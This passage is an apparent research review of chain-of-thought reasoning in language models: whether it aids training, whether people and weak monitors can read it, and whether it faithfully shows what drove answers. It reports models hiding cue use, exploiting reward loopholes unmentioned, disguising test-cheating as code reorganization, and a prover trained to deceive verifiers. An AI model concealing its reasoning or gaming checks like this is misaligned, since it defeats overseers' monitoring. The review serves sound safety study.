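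Swapping a small share of the logs lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or passed the original level. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. The swapped logs still had the right format and contained general information about mazes, but the experiments don't show what the models gained from writing them.

The content of reasoning can matter, despite the maze results, according to a later study by Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati and Palod. They used artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of organs in all the manatees of a salt marsh. They trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. For some models, they swapped the solutions between problems. For others, they scrambled the tokens in the first part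 of each solution into an unreadable block and left the remaining sentences intact.

| Solutions in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
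| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped solutions were almost no help on the longer problems. They were also worse than no solution on problems of the length used in training. The high average for swapped solutions comes from short problems, which these models could solve without written help.

With 10% of the sentences in the solutions scrambled, the models wrote a meaningless-looking block before every solution, but their performance barely dropped. With 30% scrambled, they still did far better than models that wrote no solution. Unlike the swapped solutions, the scrambled block contained names and values from the problem, which the rest of the solution could use. At least in this small setting, correct order and grammar in the first few steps seem to help readers rather than the model.

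The studies may differ because the answer to a maze is a long series of moves, which lets a model work through the problem as it writes the answer. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so any intermediate results have to go into the solution or stay inside the network. This fits the argument about serial computation, though it doesn't explain why an irrelevant log would improve a path so much.

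Both of those studies trained models that had never learned ordinary language. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, started instead from an open language model with 1 billion parameters. They put realistic errors into its GSM8K training solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through to the end of the solution. Models trained to imitate correct solutions reached 43.6% accuracy, while those trained to imitate only corrupted ones reached 13.8%. When the researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers, both kinds reached around 60%.

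After imitating eight nonsensical examples and then going through reinforcement learning, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% when it started from none. Each nonsensical example had three lines of working with false results such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning, and that too much imitation of one style may stop a model from finding better methods.

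Some of this benefit from form may be trivial. The scoring accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker, and the model that skipped imitation formatted its solutions badly. These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. With 32 attempts, the model that skipped imitation rose to 80.1%, and no other way of starting beat that by more than ten points. The eight examples may have taught little beyond where to put the answer. The experiment also used only one small model and one set of problems.

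### The part that does the work

A wrong explanation can help a model by establishing the habit of writing before answering, by showing where the answer goes, or by including useful facts among the mistakes. In all these experiments, the correct answers came from the rest of the training example or from the reward. Misra and colleagues found that models which imitated correct steps followed by a wrong answer did even worse than models which imitated wrong steps followed by a right answer. A model can make up for poor reasoning in its training data if it has a reliable way to learn which answers are right.

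For longer problems, it matters most that the text contains intermediate results from the problem at hand. This is why the lightly scrambled word problems worked and the swapped ones failed. When a model writes nothing while it is being used, as with Lampinen's agents, the useful part of an explanation is the information about which features decide the answer. In both cases, the text can help without being clear to a person or giving a complete argument that a person could check.

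The human studies partly fit this, because students gained from the inferences they made and could make them without an audience. But a student usually has to work something out before explaining it, whereas a model can learn to imitate the form of an explanation without working anything out. Better explanations are therefore weaker evidence of better understanding in a model than in a student.

There is good evidence that explanations can make a model better at solving problems, but hardly any that becoming a better explainer does. Training a model to explain its reasoning for oversight may therefore do little for its own problem solving. It could still lead to stronger agents, because anyone who has the explanations can use them to train another model to solve problems better.

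## Is the reasoning that helps a model also readable by people?

Outcome-based training doesn't reward clear writing, but a model's reasoning may stay readable anyway, in which case developers can have both capable models and readable reasoning. If the most useful reasoning turns out to be hard to read, they will have to choose how much capability or readability to give up.

### The best training text was the hardest to read

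Kambhampati's group based its call to separate reasoning from explanation on an experiment with questions about people's careers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives the fullest account of the experiment. One question lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University. He was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

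The researchers trained four small open models on about 3,800 such questions and tested them on 950 others. Two were Llama models from Meta, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion. The models learned to write some reasoning and then the answer, and the researchers compared four kinds of reasoning:

- the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, on questions it had answered correctly
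- a summary of R1's reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation of the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote from R1's reasoning
- two sentences assembled by a program, one saying how the two periods relate in time and the other quoting the fact that gives the answer

R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in every model except the larger Qwen, and the program's sentences produced the lowest. The researchers then recruited 100 people online and showed each of the four kinds to 25 of them. Each person rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

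| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

In their companion paper, Bhambri and colleagues report that R1's reasoning did significantly worse than the program's sentences on every quality they measured.

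The four texts differ in much more than clarity, so these results don't establish a direct conflict between helping models and helping people. The program's sentences run to about 45 tokens, which leaves no room to compare dates or reject a wrong employer. Though they were readable, training on them lowered accuracy on the career questions. The smaller Qwen scored 60.3% when it trained on answers alone and 52.9% when it trained on the program's sentences as well, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 44.7% to 39.6%. A fair test of readability would keep the same steps and change only the clarity of the writing.

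The same kind of readable, program-written reasoning did help with questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine, raising the smaller Qwen's score from 3.4% to 26.3%. Sentences that named the wrong category and the wrong passage raised it to only 20.3%. On the career questions, the wrong sentences worked better than the right ones for the two smallest models and slightly worse for the larger Llama. These results fit the earlier experiments with mazes and word problems, in which the value of correct steps depended heavily on the task.

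The wrong sentences were also easy to read. One model trained on them wrote that it needed the fact that Hasratyan worked for a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then correctly named the museum as the answer. A reader could understand that sentence but would learn nothing true from it about why the museum is the answer.

The ratings have a similar weakness, because the researchers asked people how well they had understood the text but didn't test their understanding. The comparison of all four kinds of reasoning also covers only small models and one type of question. It gives good evidence that people find R1's reasoning tiring, but much weaker evidence that clear reasoning makes models worse.

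### Nonsense in the middle of a solution

R1's reasoning on the career questions was long-winded but still intelligible. In 2025, Arun Jose looked for illegible reasoning by giving graduate-level science questions to 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, and having GPT-4o score how hard each stretch of text was to read. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to ordinary prose for the answer. In one chemistry problem, R1 started sensibly but ended up writing "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

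The text tended to become less readable on harder questions and later in the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, almost never wrote this way, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

To test whether the illegible text affected the answers, Jose cut off reasoning by QwQ, a model from Alibaba, where it became illegible and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This doesn't establish that the illegible text itself helped, because the cut also removed everything after it, and stopping a model halfway through a hard problem would hurt its accuracy even if the missing reasoning were perfectly readable.

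Jose's other test was better suited to the question. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose checked whether its more readable attempts were right more or less often. Readability and correctness were almost uncorrelated across all the questions (a correlation of 0.06), so Jose doubted that illegible reasoning was more effective. One possible explanation for why it appears anyway is that reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including useless words that happened to come before a useful step.

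Some of the nonsense had a simpler cause. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that Jose's host had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on 100 of the questions with a different host, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About a fifth of the original responses had scored 7 or more, but none of the new ones scored above 5. R1 was also right more often on the new host. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, its error rate fell from 78% to 48%.

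Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose thought the results for Qwen models were probably less affected, but wasn't confident. The corrected R1 results count against the idea that a capable reasoning model has to become unreadable, since the readable version of R1 solved problems better.

### Shorthand or drift?

In 2026, people on the forum LessWrong argued about why even well-run models can write oddly. An essay there, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, examined how DeepSeek-V3.2 solves puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning gets longer, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens "Dog" to "Dg". DeepSeek had penalized long reasoning in training, so this shorthand might look like the start of an efficient private language.

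But the abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. The essay attributes the abbreviations to imitation of people's hurried notes, in which "Dg" is quicker to write. The model's occasional Chinese also suggests imitation, because it sometimes replaces a character with another that sounds the same. People who type Chinese by sound often make this mistake, and since the model doesn't type, it presumably learned the mistake from their text.

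Critics of the essay pointed to OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model that wrote phrases unlike human notes, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". On science questions, o3 used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web text. Odd language also appeared in GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, where 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5.

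One of the researchers who measured o3's vocabulary argued that words drift from their normal meanings whenever developers reward only results and do nothing to prevent it. The repetition in o3 seemed to come mostly from later safety training, but the drift in meaning had started earlier. If so, a company whose models reason in clean English has probably trained them to, intentionally or not. Claude may be an example, since according to the discussion, Anthropic directly rewarded Claude's reasoning until recently, and even models trained without that reward had first learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Claude's clear prose is therefore not evidence of what reinforcement learning does when developers don't influence how the reasoning is written.

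Nostalgebraist objected that no evidence could count against this theory, since unreadable reasoning would confirm it and readable reasoning would be taken as a sign of hidden intervention. Many models from other companies, some more capable than o3, also write reasoning that is much closer to ordinary English.

The two sides disagree about how models come to write this way. The evidence doesn't settle the question, partly because companies seldom publish how they trained the reasoning or what it looks like. The two sides disagree less about whether the odd text is useful. The essay treats o3's style as a weakness that better training would remove, and one of its critics also doubted that o3 wrote this way because the style was more efficient than English. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports that strange reasoning usually still contained a small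 amount of readable reasoning that solved the problem. That readable reasoning could be very useful to a monitor that can identify it.

Human shorthand is not always easy to read, though. A busy programmer's notes can be as hard to follow as the login agent's abbreviated ones.

### Paying for one language

The legibility tax is the performance a model loses when developers require its reasoning or solutions to be easy to follow. To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek rewarded the model for the share of words that were in the intended language. It tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, and found a small loss in performance.

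*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model increasingly mixed languages during training unless it was rewarded for keeping its language consistent. The reward left math scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people preferred the consistent language.

The drop in performance doesn't show that mixing English and Chinese is a better way to reason. As the essay on shorthand's defenders noted, a model copying the notes of a bilingual mathematician would also do a little worse if its developers forbade it to switch languages. The test also measures only a small part of legibility, since a model can write nonsense entirely in English.

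Keeping a model's reasoning readable can reduce accuracy more when the reader's language is one the model handles less well. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in the user's language. When developers removed the reward for doing so, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English. Only users who read English could still follow the text, so the accuracy lost by keeping it readable depends on who has to read it.

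### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues found a clearer conflict between accuracy and readability when they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually most of the text was unintelligible even though the answers were still right.

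Paid reviewers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably with solutions the model wrote before the training. With solutions it wrote afterwards, they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on questions that the model itself often got wrong. Users most need to be able to check the model's work on those questions.

The researchers' remedy was the game described earlier, in which a large "prover" writes solutions for a small "verifier" to check. They first divided the training problems in half, so that the two models never trained on the same ones. Each round of training then went as follows:

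1. They trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. They gave the prover a problem and told it, at random, to write either a correct solution (the helpful role) or a convincing wrong one (the sneaky role).
3. The verifier scored a batch of the prover's solutions to the problem, and the researchers subtracted the average score from each. Calling the result v, they set the reward like this:

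> v, if v is above zero and the solution suits the role
> −v, if v is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
> −1, if v is zero or below

4. They trained the prover on these rewards, typically until the sneaky solutions convinced the verifier as well as the helpful ones did. Those sneaky solutions then became examples for the next verifier.

Both models went back to their starting point at the beginning of each round, so only the verifier's examples changed.

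This reward penalizes a correct solution if the verifier finds it less convincing than average. A reward closer to the game's formal version, which puts correctness first, worked less well. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any math.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover moved from obvious blunders to subtle ones, such as translating one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. The verifiers became harder to fool, and separate models trained only to deceive them took longer to succeed. The reviewers got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They got worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

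At the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, and this difference is the legibility tax.

The researchers were surprised that writing solutions for a small model also made them clearer to people. This worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions scored well but were hard to read. The verifier apparently has to be weak enough to need clear steps but still able to follow them.

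The accuracy lost by training for legibility may be smaller than this experiment suggests, because the prover's working also had to serve as its finished solution. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its working into a proof that people can check. Sakana AI later trained small teacher models to explain solutions they were given, and found that explanations can improve without restricting how the solver reasons, although the explanations were written for other models.

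The experiment also used easy problems with known answers. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained to make its reasoning readable on work that takes an agent hours, or how to train a verifier when nobody knows the right answer.

### When the reader is a weaker model

Since models do most of the monitoring, reasoning may need to be readable to them more than to people. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on math, science and law-school logic questions. They showed a small model the first few percent of a stronger model's reasoning and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer portions. Their main measure, averaged over two small models, was

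> transfer utility = average, over all values of x, of the small model's accuracy after it reads the first x% of the reasoning

Reasoning scores well if each added part helps the small model reach the answer, and badly if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in. The table gives results for half of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Length of reasoning (1 = shortest) | Transfer utility (1 = best) |
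|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models produce the reasoning that is least useful to weaker ones. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 tied for third in accuracy and came first and third in transfer utility. Across all 12 models, transfer utility had only a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39) and a much stronger positive correlation with reasoning length (0.68), though length alone didn't explain the ranking. Terse reasoning seems to be a bigger problem for weaker models than the capability of the model that produced it.

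The people in Bhambri's study found R1's reasoning exhausting, but small models made better use of it than of most other models' reasoning. A person has to search a long text for the few steps that matter. For a small model that has to continue the work, repetition does less harm than a missing step.

Transfer utility also predicted how well a small monitor could check math. The monitor read solutions to problems that most of the 12 models had failed and tried to identify the incorrect solutions. The researchers scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalized both missed errors and false alarms. It scored 0.85 on R1's reasoning and 0.80 on Kimi's, but 0.47 on gpt-oss-120b's. It scored higher, 0.63, on the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller and less accurate model from the same family.

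On science questions, the connection disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A monitor can recheck a sum using only the text, but to recheck a claim about chemistry it must already know the relevant chemistry, however clearly the other model states the claim.

These correlations don't prove that training for transfer utility would make models easier to monitor. Developers could still try it, since they don't seem to be selecting for transfer utility now. Roytburg and colleagues scored the reasoning with three reward models, which developers use to rate text during training. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility.

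### Steps that people can check one at a time

Clearer reasoning doesn't always need special training. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models one worked example in a strict format. Each step lists its goal, premises, partial result and the earlier steps it uses. A person can then check a step without keeping the whole solution in mind, or correct it and have the model redo only the steps that follow.

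Schröppel compared this format with an ordinary chain of thought on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy, structured steps | Accuracy, ordinary | Tokens, structured steps | Tokens, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 95.9% | 95.3% | 1,089 | 345 |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 94.3% | 94.1% | 1,115 | 301 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 48.7% | 36.7% | 1,172 | 338 |

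The larger models stayed as accurate as before and the smallest gained 12 points, so legibility did not reduce accuracy. However, the larger models were already close to perfect on these problems, and a harder test might have revealed a drop.

The format used about three times as much text as an ordinary chain of thought. Part of the increase is markup, but steps that stand alone also have to repeat facts that ordinary reasoning leaves implicit. Users found the format easier and more useful, but they were no better at judging whether the answers were right.

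### When the two aims conflict

In these experiments, the drawback of readable reasoning is mainly its length. The login agent could expand "3600 exp, rtry no rnw, pch auth" into three plain sentences without changing its repair, using a few dozen more tokens. If a developer penalizes every token, the agent has an incentive to omit those sentences, and a weak monitor loses steps it needed. A developer who accepts the longer text can probably keep the reasoning readable and preserve most of the agent's problem-solving ability.

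Requiring readable reasoning lowers accuracy when it pulls a model away from what it does best, as when a small model has to reason in a language it knows less well. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that readability and accuracy can conflict more widely. It shows that long training for correct answers can ruin the clarity of solutions, and that restoring clarity sacrifices some accuracy. It doesn't show that the unreadable solutions were correct because they were unreadable, and neither Jose's repeated attempts nor the repaired R1 suggests that nonsense helps a model think.

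Another conflict remains even when the reasoning is written clearly. A model working on a hard problem benefits from trying approaches that fail and checking results more than once, but a person with 45 seconds to read wants only the few steps that decide the answer.

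## Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Clear notes can still be false. The login agent that set a day-long credential and then wrote about renewing it is an invented example, but language models do similar things in tests, and someone reading only the text often can't tell that it's false.

Davies and Bearman list three ways written reasoning can fail to show what drove the answer. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to keep writing to reach the answer, but compute it internally in ways the words don't describe. It may hide information in its choice and order of words (steganography).

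To find after-the-fact justifications, researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, they cut or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. To look for content hidden in the wording, they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether the model does worse. They can also compare the reasoning with the network's internal computation, but this takes much more work.

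### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date. Their prompts contained several worked multiple-choice questions. In one version, the researchers rearranged the options in these questions so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote reasoning that made (A) sound right. Across 13 kinds of task, biases of this sort lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

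According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this result rules out the simplest picture of a chain of thought, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. The post also questions whether there was reason to expect that picture to hold.

People's explanations can also leave out what drove their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by thinking of a sensible reason for it, much as an onlooker would.

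Turpin's models reasoned in writing only because a prompt told them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to exploit it, but on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned doing so. Outcome-based training made the reasoning slightly more faithful at first, but the improvement soon leveled off.

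Some of these omissions may not be unfaithful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can get a multiple-choice question wrong once and right the next time by luck. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without any hint, the model got 52 wrong the first time, then got 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's researchers later corrected for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has ruled out one or two options will guess right more often than that. METR also found that small changes in how a clue appeared could change how often the model acknowledged it.

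A newer version of the test largely avoids the guessing problem. *CRoS* (2026), which introduces a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful, uses open-ended questions that the model normally gets right and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, it almost certainly used the hint.

### What current models leave out

Agents get much of their information from files, emails and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of information affects what models disclose, using 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model receives evidence of the user's politics either in the user's message or from a tool. The evidence is either a plain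 summary or raw material, such as old emails, from which the model has to infer the user's preference.

The researchers didn't give a model credit for merely mentioning the preference. Its reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer. They then calculated

> silent adoption = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and D is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, silent adoption is 20%.

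All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference.

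The comparison between sources is more trustworthy than the absolute rates. A second judge model found more disclosure in every model than the first judge did. Answers also followed the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, and since each question had two sides, a model that ignored the evidence would often have agreed with the user anyway. But chance doesn't readily explain why models disclosed less when the same words came from a tool. That lower disclosure is a problem for anyone monitoring an agent. The login agent, for example, may pick up a manager's preference from an old message that the request doesn't mention.

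OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem in a leading model that the company released in September 2026. In one set of health questions, OpenAI added information to the input and asked a monitor whether it had affected Astra's answer. The information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of it. Longer reasoning didn't solve this. In this test, a monitor learned less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but more from Astra's final answers than from Sol's, because Astra's cited the added information more often.

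OpenAI also gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code reorganization. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. It attributes most of Astra's overall decline in monitorability to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs.

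The trend differs between companies. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. They also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't easily compare companies.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model might answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each argument can look sound on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the problem. *Would this change your answer?* also found cases where the reasoning left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it, even though it didn't give a false cause.

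### Cutting and changing the text

A model that fails to mention a hint may still depend on the rest of its reasoning. In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing models through what they write, and in 2023 led a study at Anthropic that tested whether a large model's answers depended on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer. They also inserted mistakes and reworded the text.

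Writing a chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Rewording the chain of thought did little harm, so its exact phrasing didn't seem to contain hidden useful information.

The researchers also found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than models with 810 million or 175 billion did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* questions whether the measure captures faithfulness or just accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without written steps depends on them less, so the same model can look faithful on hard questions and unfaithful on easy ones. The result therefore may not show that written reasoning has less effect on answers as models grow.

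This work's findings about particular models are now out of date, but researchers still use its method. For instance, Mouseli and Moayedi's file agent often moved a locked file when given reasoning written for a different situation, which is good evidence that the text affected its actions.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a chain of thought. They stopped a model just before the step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step.

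> importance of a step = chance of reaching the original answer after the step − chance before it

In a geometry problem, the model wrote two lines that look equally important to a reader, but only one changed its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

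Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers thought the narrator was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that substantially affected the verdict. When a cue suggested that the narrator had done nothing wrong, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. The cue had usually settled the verdict before the reasoning began. This helps explain why OpenAI's monitors did so badly on Scruples, a test built from the same collection of stories.

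A step can score low on importance and still be useful, though. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression. If it reliably gets every part right, its chance of success stays close to 100% throughout, so no step appears important, even though replacing one might make the model fail. The measure finds the points where the outcome was in doubt, and can miss work that the model always does correctly.

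### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues also asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. In the main experiment, these judges read math solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its long reasoning mode switched off. Fewer than one step in 50 was important, so a judge could easily pick steps that only sounded important.

Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained the judges on measured examples. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, these shares were truly important:

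| Type of solution | Share that were important | Limit set by measurement noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Correct answer | 8–16% | 72% |

The judges may have done well on wrong solutions partly because the error often came at the end, where the model stated an answer that its reasoning hadn't led to, and a judge can learn to check there. Finding the step that made a correct solution work is harder, and using a larger trained judge barely helped.

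These judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and the main experiment didn't include long reasoning by leading models, so a stronger judge might do better. The judges also had to identify what changed the model's chance of success, which is different from what makes a solution valid. A reader could check a whole proof correctly without knowing which line the model had been likely to get wrong. But a person who skims an agent's notes for the decisive moment will probably choose the wrong one.

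### Comparing the text with the network

The best-known comparison of a model's account with its internal computation comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced which internal features contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two paths gave 95. The model instead described the method taught in school, a mismatch that Barez and colleagues used as a warning.

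The model had probably learned to add and to describe addition from different material. People's explanations in its training text describe carrying the 1, and nothing there describes the method the network developed. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings, the model's account is what a sensible person would expect.

This is a narrow example, because the model gave the answer immediately and explained it afterwards. By contrast, when a model writes carries in a scratchpad, it reads each one back and uses it for the next digit. The study shows that a model can be wrong about how it did something without writing out the steps, but it provides much less evidence about work the model does in writing.

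Internal evidence is also hard to get for more complicated behavior. Li and colleagues, whose jury of models misjudged security analyses, looked for signs of DeepSeek-14B's written reasoning in its internal activity. They could detect from that activity whether the model had identified a flaw, but a program that read only the text did about as well. Suppressing the pattern they found changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. The pattern probably had some influence on the verdict, but this is far from a full account of how the model reached it.

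### Working out an answer or justifying one

Many of the worst faithfulness results come from questions where the model had little to work out. If a prompt says that the answer is A, the model can pick this up in a single forward pass and use its chain of thought to make A look reasonable. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this rationalization, and distinguish it from computation, in which the model has to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. A reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used the argument from necessity to object that the paper's hints and loopholes needed almost no hidden thought, whereas a plan to deceive a developer might need a great deal.

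METR tested this by making the clues harder. It collected 199 difficult math problems with whole-number answers and gave each model only the ones it had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright. Others had to be worked out. In one, an exchange of emails describes a donkey that eats 3 inches of pasta and has 8 inches left. The emails say to add 4 to the original length of 11 inches, which gives 15.

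METR first asked the models to solve each clue without written reasoning, which identified the clues they couldn't use unless they wrote something down. It then examined 21,272 attempts with those clues and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned that it was using a clue.

That standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but the calculation is visible. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense, but unfaithful in the strict sense because the model doesn't disclose that it used the clue. By the strict standard, models were often unfaithful even with complex clues.

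A monitor may be able to tell that a model used a clue even if the model doesn't admit it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when a model could understand the clue at once, though models were most likely to leave those clues unmentioned. A model that can't solve a problem tends to leave signs of this, such as an answer that doesn't follow from its work.

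A monitor would probably get worse results than these in practice. METR's prompt pushed the models hard to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The honest attempts involved easier problems and different prompts, so o3 may have been partly detecting those differences. METR also tested only Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, which are no longer current.

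METR itself expects monitoring to miss simple influences, such as the effect of an applicant's race on how a model reads a résumé. The later results on Astra and on user preferences fit this.

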